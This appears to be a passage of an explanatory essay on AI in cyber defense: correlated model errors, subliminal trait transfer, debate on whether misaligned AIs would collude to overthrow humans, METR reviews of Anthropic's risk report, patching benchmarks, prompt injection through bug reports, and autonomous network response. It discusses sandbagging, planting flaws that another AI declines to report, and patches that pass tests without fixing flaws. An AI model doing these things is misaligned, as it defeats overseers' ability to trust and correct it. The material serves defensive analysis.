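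Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers a version of this problem called "diffuse sandbagging", in which an AI deliberately performs slightly below its ability on many tasks. Anthropic judges that its precautions would probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The company could use a second reviewing AI from another supplier, but this helps only if the two tend to miss different flaws. Research on language models suggests that different models' mistakes overlap much more than they would by chance, but not completely.

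Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong, because any two good models will agree on many right answers. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, every question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual pairs agreed 60% of the time. On the other, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

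Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Shared errors also make models worse at checking each other. Models used as graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a grader that makes the same mistake marks it as correct.

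Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, whereas averaging three independent forecasters would reduce it by two thirds. A health ministry that asked all three models how far an outbreak would spread would therefore learn little more than if it had asked one.

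Defenders may be able to choose models whose failures overlap less. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. To measure how many patterns two models' answers shared, they compared the file size when the answers were compressed together with the total size when they were compressed separately. After correcting for character frequency, they tested whether this measure predicted which of the 703 pairs would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

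Pairs of models with fewer shared patterns were modestly less likely to fail together. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. When similarity was measured by the meaning of the answers, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. A company that picked two models because they seemed to have different opinions might therefore gain nothing. Even the pairs with the fewest shared patterns failed together more often than chance would predict, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether combining such models makes a system more reliable.

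The damage from shared errors also depends on how defenders combine the models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. It is hard to tell which model is right about a legal question without already knowing the answer, but an engineer can often confirm a reported software flaw by exploiting it in a test. Defenders looking for software flaws should therefore investigate flaws that even one model reports instead of taking a vote.

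Studies of code support this up to a point. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) compared five models and found that each caught flaws that others missed. Even copies of one model from different stages of its training caught different flaws. At Airbnb, GPT-5.5 read a file three times without reporting that it loaded data in a notoriously dangerous way, a problem Sonnet reliably caught. In another case, Sonnet called some code merely unconventional, but GPT-5.5 recognized that it let anyone perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user. However, *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which promotes a specialized security model, found some code samples on which every model it tested failed, general and specialized alike, so using all of the models on those samples would have been no better than using one.

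### Can one model pass its aims to another?

All of these studies measure shared mistakes, which two models could make without having any hidden aims. Models pursuing the same aim could also make different mistakes. The evidence on shared aims is thinner, and much of it comes from research on "subliminal learning". In these experiments, a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a preference for a color, produces material unrelated to the trait. Researchers then train a "student" model on that material, and the student picks up the trait.

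*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model trained on its paraphrases, even when the paraphrases keep the meaning of the original text. A keyword search of the paraphrases found no sign of the trait, and the trait passed to the student even when the meaning of the text opposed it. The paper also describes two results from 2025. Cloud and colleagues showed that misalignment can pass from teacher to student. Draganov and colleagues found that traits can pass between models built on different base models, although the text in their experiment still contained associations that a reviewer might detect.

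Related traits may transfer between models in clusters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 color traits, among others, and found that student models picked up similar traits together at first, with the differences becoming clearer as training continued.

Suppose a health agency distrusts a leading company's AI and builds a small model instead, but saves money by training it on text that the leading AI wrote. The agency's staff could read every line and find nothing wrong, and the model could still inherit some of the leading AI's tendencies. Demski mentioned this kind of contamination when he doubted that more AI companies would produce more independent AIs. But the experiments do not show that a complicated plan would be passed on this way. A liking for a color is much simpler than a plan to take over the world, and a model could inherit a general tendency to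 misbehave without any loyalty to the AI that wrote its training text.

### Would misaligned AIs cooperate against humans?

AIs with different aims might still help each other. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and share the gains. If so, buying AIs from unrelated companies would not protect a defender. One AI could plant a flaw and another could agree not to report it, even if the two had never made the same mistake on a benchmark.

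The commenter GideonF thought that one of the AIs might do better by siding with humans. If three AIs split the future equally, each would get a third, but one of them could instead offer to use humanity's resources to defeat the other two in exchange for, say, 80% of the reachable universe. Ruthenis replied that humans could not make a genuine deal with a superintelligence because they could not enforce it or verify that the AI would comply, and that the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful. Ruthenis added that if humans asked for tools to bind the AI to the deal, it would make sure the tools did not work.

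Davidson was more hopeful, because even one misaligned AI that sided with humans could inform on all the others. Humans can also make offers openly and back them with legal institutions that they intend to uphold. AIs plotting a takeover cannot use those institutions, and they plan to lie and break the law, so they have less reason to believe each other's promises. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another once they have undermined the rule of law. Humans might also not need to offer much. An AI that gains less and less from each additional resource might settle for a small share, and only a few people would have to agree to provide it.

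Finnveden favored offering AIs deals but did not expect them to reliably prevent a takeover. The AIs would probably find a way to communicate, and they could try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after a takeover, so that none had to rely on promises. Humans might also fail to make a good enough offer. Even if credibly offering AIs a large share of all future resources could prevent a takeover, Finnveden put the chance that humans would make such an offer below 50%. A few individuals could give an AI a large bitcoin wallet, but they would struggle to give it legal rights that nobody would later reverse.

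Finnveden also expected that, beyond some level of capability, people would become unable to judge AIs' arguments about which AIs were misaligned. Davidson found this plausible but thought there might be strong evidence simple enough for people to understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself off its company's servers. He accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, but that humans might not.

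Ruthenis's objection is most convincing against GideonF's version of the deal, in which humans help an AI win and then hope that it keeps its word. An AI that shows engineers a planted flaw has already given them something they can check, so the AI must trust them to reward it. Companies could try a simple version of this now by rewarding a reviewing AI for every confirmed flaw it finds in another AI's patches. The reward would have less effect on an AI that expected to gain more from a takeover than any company could offer.

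### How much of the present safety comes from weakness?

A plot requires AIs that are both able and inclined to carry it out. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The estimate covers the period up to July 15. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they can use covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

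Anthropic separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which could make a defensive AI work well for years and then fail during a critical attack. Anthropic judges the expected harm from this misalignment to be low, but concedes that it may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that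 its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

If METR is right, the models of July 2026 probably could not have carried out a catastrophic plot, whatever their aims, but newer models may soon be able to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's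 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, which is a problem for a safety argument that depends on measuring them.

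A company that relies on a rented model may not know when the model has changed. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri note that they used the supplier's general names for the models instead of dated versions, so an update could change a model's behavior. METR's judgment that the July models were too limited to pose much risk would not cover the models that replace them.

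## AI that finds and patches software flaws

Most large programs contain mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Finding them used to be the slow part of software security, but according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models now find them faster than people can verify, report and patch them. An AI could do much of this work too, including writing a fix, adding it to the program's official code and installing it on users' machines, but each of these steps gives it more power to do damage.

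### One flaw, from scan to installation

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. In mruby, a compiler translates a program into simpler instructions, and an interpreter carries them out. When a function receives 15 or more values, the compiler should pack them into a list. In one kind of call, the compiler's count was off by one, so it left 15 values unpacked. The interpreter still tried to read a list, so it read the wrong part of memory. Attackers can sometimes exploit this kind of error.

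Suppose an AI handles this flaw from start to finish. It needs only read access to scan the code. Anyone can read mruby's code, but if it were a company's private code, whoever ran the model could learn where the company was vulnerable. Engineers can check a flaw that the AI reports, but they cannot easily tell whether it missed others.

Next the AI tries to reproduce the flaw by writing a short program that makes mruby crash. It has to run code to do this, but it can use an isolated computer. This step is the easiest to check because anyone can repeat the crash. Researchers call such a program a proof of concept, and they usually keep it private until a fix is available because it could help an attacker.

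The AI then drafts a patch, which requires the authority to propose changes. mruby's developers had fixed the flaw by correcting the count in the compiler. An AI agent that Shen and colleagues tested on the same flaw instead added a check to the interpreter at the point of the crash.

Next, an automated testing program reruns the crashing input and the project's ordinary tests. The AI must not be able to edit those tests or report the results itself. The agent's patch stopped the reported crash, but other functions in the interpreter still read the wrong memory in similar calls. And when the first of the 15 values was itself a list, mruby used that list in place of all 15 and produced a wrong answer without warning.

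A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, would then review the patch. Someone who knows mruby well might ask why the interpreter was receiving unpacked values at all. A second AI could review the patch with only read authority, but if its approval is enough to add the patch to the project, it effectively has act authority.

Merging puts the patch into the project's official code. An AI that merges patches can change that code but not yet the software on anyone's computer, and other developers can see and reverse the change. The project then releases a new version, normally with a digital signature that shows users it is genuine. An AI that holds the signing key could publish anything under the project's name, so outsiders need to be able to compare the release with the merged code. A release can also leave out a fix by accident. *Finding missing security backports with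 Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers added to a project's main code but not to a released version, which Nisimi calls "backport gaps".

Finally, users install the new version. An AI that does this for them can change their machines, often with administrator privileges. A careful organization can try the update on a few machines first, but this mostly shows whether the software still runs and gives little evidence about whether the flaw is gone.

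### Suggesting, merging and installing

Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for companies, only suggests patches. A person must review and approve each one, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A bad suggestion wastes some of the reviewer's time but harms the company only if the reviewer approves it. As with the office firewall, the AI stays outside the trusted base only while the reviewer understands the changes.

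A project could instead let an AI merge any patch that stops the crash and passes the tests. The AI would merge the mruby patch unless the tests happened to cover the other functions. Both the AI and the tests would be in the trusted base. People could still notice a mistake before the next release, but nobody would be responsible for looking.

According to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025), open-source communities traditionally assumed that everyone who offered code meant well, until a user called "Jia Tan" tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in several versions of Linux. An AI with authority to merge its own patches would be a contributor that could change a project's code without anyone having to review it.

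Automatic installation is often useful. Phones and browsers update themselves, and their owners rely on the developer to have reviewed the update. The risk is much greater if an AI also wrote and merged the patch without human review, because a mistake could then reach millions of machines. A company can often restore the previous version of its own website within minutes, but it may need weeks to repair equipment that no longer starts. Removing a bad patch also does not remove an attacker who has already used it to get in.

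### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. After a month, these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and has published much more about those results than about the partners' findings.

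By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms or, in a few cases, Anthropic had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, and 75 of them had been fixed.

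One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, which would let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's site. wolfSSL's maintainers patched the flaw.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded. A high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed high or critical flaws to report.

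Companies repaired their own code much faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. A company can have its own engineers review and merge a patch the same day, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers whom outsiders have to contact privately. The 75 open-source patches include only high or critical flaws, so they are not directly comparable with the 2,100. Including less serious flaws, maintainers had patched 97 of those Anthropic reported by then. None of these counts measures how many patches were correct.

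The engineer Alan Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals that Anthropic published in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November. These totals include flaws of every severity:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
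| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from about 6% to 12%. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that this rate covers only about 17% of the suspected flaws. The rate also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

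Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, which left part of the sorting to the maintainers. Some maintainers had asked for everything at once. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives an October figure of nearly 5,000 unverified reports, but Anthropic later lowered its totals after finding that many reports duplicated its own earlier ones.

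### Doubts about the numbers

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but could not understand why almost none had been patched. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also rejected the widespread belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

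The overload that maintainers describe could explain the shortage of patches, but Schneier's complaint about trust is harder to answer. Anthropic publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check them against the hash, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding. But a matching hash doesn't show that the finding mattered. The public record also leaves out most of the 37,966 suspected flaws and everything that partner companies found and fixed privately.

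VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes. Just 15 of those had been added since September, while the number of suspected flaws grew by nearly 12,000. KIberblick found that VulnCheck had counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers had released a fix. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it, like Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the debate. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic. That might mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that the fixes arrived in time.

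The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have published a more detailed check. In May, Mythos reported five "confirmed" flaws in curl. After several hours of work, the lead developer Daniel Stenberg and his colleagues accepted one, of low severity. In November they received 45 more reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that open-source projects can join. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were security flaws, all minor, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs.

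The remaining report recommended replacing curl's correct method with one that would have introduced the flaw the report warned about. A few of the other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a long report and write the fix. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they far too readily classified bugs as security flaws. curl is only one project and has been examined unusually closely, so a neglected program might well yield more serious flaws.

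### How good are the patches?

If people are the bottleneck, one remedy is to let AI do the whole job. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software on their own. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not intervene after deploying their systems. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system Buttercup came second, reports that teams earned points for finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them, with rewards for speed and accuracy.

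In the August 2025 final, the systems looked for flaws that the organizers had planted in real programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that they found 54 of 70 known flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. Elsewhere, DARPA gives rates of 86% and 68%, apparently because it divided by 63, the number of planted flaws that Shen and colleagues count. By either measure, the systems did much better than in the 2024 semifinal, when they found 37% and patched 25%. A completed task cost about $152.

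These are combined results for all the finalists, so no single system necessarily did as well. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* adds that they supplied 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java programs. *PatchIsland* notes that the organizers checked the submitted patches by hand afterwards, so the contest automated patching but still relied on people to judge the patches. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, found a persistent gap between what the techniques could do and how reliably the systems worked.

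Shen and colleagues studied how many AI-written patches remove the underlying flaw. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of 300 tasks on an earlier benchmark that checked only whether the original crash had stopped. But about a quarter of the patches from the three agents they examined were very similar to the developers' published fixes, so the models may have remembered some answers from training. The agents also tended to change the code that appeared in the crash report, even when the cause was elsewhere.

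PatchBench, the benchmark they published in September 2026, makes both shortcuts harder. It has 213 tasks from 32 real C and C++ projects. The researchers chose flaws whose cause did not appear in the crash report, moved each one into a newer version of its project, and altered the surrounding code so that a remembered fix would not fit. They also prepared a correct patch for each flaw by hand. To count as a solution, an agent's patch had to prevent crashes on many variations of the original crashing input, give the same output as the correct patch on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests.

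Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol again came first, stopping the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks but solving only 59.2%. On average, the 11 agents stopped the crash in 83.1% of tasks and solved 45.3%, so a team that tested only for the crash would have accepted many bad patches. The top three systems from DARPA's contest solved 48.4%, 42.7% and 29.6%, partly because their designs suited older models or ended some runs too early. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted Codex's score by only about two percentage points. The agents would probably do better on ordinary flaws, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult ones, and newer models may also do better.

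The most common failure, as in the mruby example, was to add a narrow check near the crash and leave other routes to the flaw open. This happened in 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the crash but failed another check. Some patches changed the program's results or rejected harmless input. Buttercup stopped a crash in nDPI, a program that identifies types of network traffic, by deleting the entire block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections. A company that used nDPI to look for intruders would have lost that information.

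Patches that added new memory errors were rarer. On average, about 4% failed a check for such errors on harmless inputs. When the researchers manually reviewed patches that had passed every test in PatchBench, they found that about 7% of those from Codex left part of the flaw in place. They also cite an earlier study in which 16% to 38% of the patches that passed all the automatic checks were wrong.

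Using several agents would help less than their individual scores suggest. All 11 failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks. If their failures had been independent, with the same individual success rates, we would expect all 11 to fail on fewer than one task. The overlap may be because several agents shared a model and some flaws are harder than others, but a project that sent a difficult flaw to all 11 could still have received 11 bad patches.

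### How attackers can mislead a patching agent

A software project has to accept reports from strangers if it wants to hear about flaws, so attackers can easily put text in front of a patching agent. They could hide instructions in a bug report, as in other prompt injections. They could also mislead the agent by describing a flaw that does not exist. For example, a report might blame a security check for a fault and recommend removing it. Acting on such a report would be part of the agent's normal job, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions might find nothing suspicious.

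The backwards report that curl received shows that this could happen even without an attacker. Stenberg's team rejected the suggestion because they understood the code. An agent with authority to merge patches might have accepted it, especially if curl's tests did not cover the relevant check. Asking for a proof of concept would stop many false reports, but an attacker could combine a real crash with a false explanation of its cause.

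*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most attacks on AI agents succeed without inside knowledge of the model. Defensive research has focused on injected instructions and paid less attention to other ways of manipulating an agent. Projects can limit the damage if the agent that reads strangers' reports runs in isolation and only proposes patches, and someone who has looked at the code itself decides what to merge.

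An attacker may also be able to corrupt an agent before it sees any bug report. Some experimental coding agents improve themselves by attempting a benchmark, studying the results and rewriting their own instructions or tools. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) investigated whether someone who controlled only the benchmark could make later versions of an agent write insecure code. The title refers to a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that could put a backdoor into every compiler it built, even from clean source code.

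Roesner and Kohno gave three such agents benchmarks that led them towards insecure solutions. In one experiment, the agent Hyperagents, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote itself instructions that often made it switch off the check that a website is genuine, even on ordinary tasks that gave it no reason to. The contamination often persisted after further rounds of improvement on clean benchmarks.

The attack failed with many combinations of flaw, benchmark and model. Another agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, became vulnerable only after the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, which a real attacker could not have done. The original prompt asked for general improvements instead of solutions to particular tasks, and this seems to have protected the agent. The underlying models did not change in any of these experiments. The harmful changes were in instructions and tools that a person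 could read, so a team that reviewed its agent's changes to itself might catch them, though this review would also take people's time.

### The pressure to drop human review

Security teams have good reasons to want faster patches. Shen and colleagues cite a finding that software suppliers took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret while developers prepare a fix is less useful. He wants projects to patch and release more quickly. Attackers can act without permission, but Shahriar and colleagues found that defensive agents often have to wait for human approval.

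The number of reports adds to the pressure. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the curl project would handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public from October 26, which lets volunteers help but also lets attackers read the reports. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for its models, partly to help automate scanning and patching of open-source software.

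Suppose a project has 100 known flaws, and an AI writes a patch for each, but only 70 of the patches are correct. If the maintainers install them all without review, 70 flaws are fixed on the first day. If they review the patches first, at ten a week, the last correct one may not be installed until the tenth week, and criminals can look for the unpatched flaws in the meantime. If the AI is loyal and its mistakes are random, skipping review may well be the better defense against criminals who attack whatever flaws they can find.

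However, the other 30 flaws would now have patches that look finished, so the maintainers would probably mark them as fixed. In an open-source project, an attacker can also read each new patch to locate the flaw, then test whether a slightly different attack still works. A bad patch for a flaw that nobody else has found can therefore be worse than no patch. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, even a partial patch may help.

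Review also gives a project its best chance to catch a disloyal AI before it has tried many times to plant a flaw. Automated tests are a weaker protection, since an AI that can see them can write a harmful patch that passes. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with limited authority or behavior that people can audit.

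Projects can keep their reviewers and still save them time. KIberblick runs a small AI scanning project that checks every finding and attaches evidence before contacting a maintainer. KIberblick says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and 80% now have fixes. The numbers are small, and checking each finding takes time, but maintainers receive far fewer useless reports. Mathematical proofs could also replace part of the reviewer's work where a project can state exactly what its program should do.

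For urgent flaws, an AI could be allowed to take a temporary measure, such as switching off the affected feature for a day while a maintainer reviews the permanent patch. This resembles the office program that could only block an address for an hour. The AI could not add new code, but users would lose the feature, and an attacker might trigger the shutdown. A company can arrange this fairly easily for a website on its own servers, but the maintainers of wolfSSL cannot do it for billions of devices that belong to other people.

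## AI that detects and responds to attacks on live networks

Some organizations want AI agents that can disconnect machines and lock accounts without asking anyone, because a hospital with an intruder on its network at 2 a.m. may not be able to wait until morning. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a notice from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists three ways for defenders to use advanced AI: hardening systems in advance, improving detection and investigation, and automating the response. Patch writing belongs to the first, and a maintainer who is unsure about a patch can hold it for review. The other two happen on systems in use, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reviews it.

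### From a log entry to a locked account

Suppose a hospital with 2,000 computers has an AI agent watching its network. A program called a sensor runs on each computer and records who logged in, which programs started and which outside addresses they contacted. The agent only has to read these logs, but the sensor usually needs much deeper access to the computer, because malware could otherwise hide from it.

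Next, a scoring program rates how suspicious each event is. A billing clerk's login at 2 a.m. from a foreign address would get a high score. Nearly all events on a network are harmless, so even an accurate program raises mostly false alarms. Say the hospital records 10 million events a day, and ten belong to a real intrusion. If the program catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000, it will raise about 1,009 alerts, nine of them real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take 21 analysts an eight-hour shift.

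An agent can do most of that checking. It looks up the clerk's earlier logins, sees what her laptop did next and searches for other computers that contacted the same address. If it concludes that someone has stolen her password, an analyst can check the log entries it cites. The alerts it dismisses are a bigger problem, because nobody is going to reopen a thousand closed cases every day. If the agent wrongly dismisses a real attack, the staff may find out only when the intruder does some damage.

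Finally, the agent can respond by isolating the laptop, which cuts it off from everything except the security team, or by revoking the clerk's access, which logs her out until she proves who she is. Suppose its investigation clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms eight of the nine real ones. It would then act 18 times a day, and ten of those actions would affect innocent staff. If each mistake takes half an hour to fix, the hospital loses five hours of work a day. The hospital might well accept that loss, provided the agent never isolates the server that handles prescriptions.

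### The case for acting without approval

An agent that can only propose actions is little better than an alarm against an intruder that spreads quickly. Suppose the intruder starts with the clerk's laptop and doubles the number of infected computers every ten minutes. If the agent isolates the laptop within a minute, the hospital loses one computer. If the agent has to wait an hour for an analyst to wake up and approve, the intruder will have infected 64 computers by then, and it will have infected the whole hospital after 110 minutes if nobody stops it.

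Security agencies expect attacks to get faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that AI lets attackers do some work, such as finding flaws and scouting a network, in minutes instead of weeks. The agency also expected fully autonomous attacks soon. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform both attack and defense within months.

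The case for speed still rests partly on forecasts. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the June warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC continued its warnings in November, when it predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

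The hospital also has options between full autonomy and waiting for the analyst. It could let the agent isolate any ordinary laptop for an hour, during which the analyst confirms or cancels the decision, but require approval before the agent isolates the prescription server. An intruder who learned of this exception would have a reason to target that server, so the hospital would need to protect it in some other way.

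### The CrowdStrike outage

Defensive software can do great harm even when no AI agent controls it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers running its software, including many in hospitals, airlines and banks.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect and stop malware that hides from ordinary programs. A bug in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but a bug in the kernel can crash the whole computer. To keep up with new attacks, CrowdStrike frequently sent its sensors new files of detection rules. That day's file contained a rule that used 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program missed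 the mismatch because it was also written for 21 pieces of information, and earlier rules of this type had never needed the last one.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again every time they restarted, and someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of all Windows computers were affected.

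Customers could delay new versions of the sensor but not the rule files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. If it had first sent this file to 1% of those computers and waited, only about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, but these make customers in later stages wait for rules that might stop a new attack.

The outage shows how much damage privileged security software can do when an honest supplier makes an ordinary mistake. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, which could make different kinds of mistakes. CrowdStrike could have found this fault by loading the file on a single Windows computer, but an agent decides whether to isolate a server based on that night's logs, and no one can test that decision in advance. An agent's mistake might affect only one hospital, but if a routine update to a popular program looked like malware, copies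 of the same agent at a thousand companies could cut off every computer that installed it.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

Britain has the most ambitious public plan for defensive agents. In May 2026, Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, announced a national system to protect energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reported that it was to be operational within five years. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, published more details of this "Cyber Shield" on July 7 but gave no timeline.

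The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes "red" agents that probe systems for weaknesses, paired with "blue" agents that defend them in real time. The organizations that own the systems would control the agents. Some of the six functions the NCSC wants are much closer to reality than others. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC acknowledged that parts of the plan need significant research progress. The NCSC also wants to work with the leading AI companies, which raises the question of how far a "sovereign" defense can depend on foreign suppliers.

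Scanning requires little more than permission to read data, but other functions require much more authority. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, system owners would authorize agents to make "significant real-time changes". Agents would also share what they learn about intruders across organizations, and automated systems would block malicious internet domains nationwide. That could protect every hospital in the country minutes after the first one came under attack. But if a single agent's report were enough to trigger a block, anyone who fooled that agent could cut the country off from a legitimate service. The NCSC intends to secure the messages between agents, but that would not prevent this, because the mistaken report would still be a genuine message from that agent.

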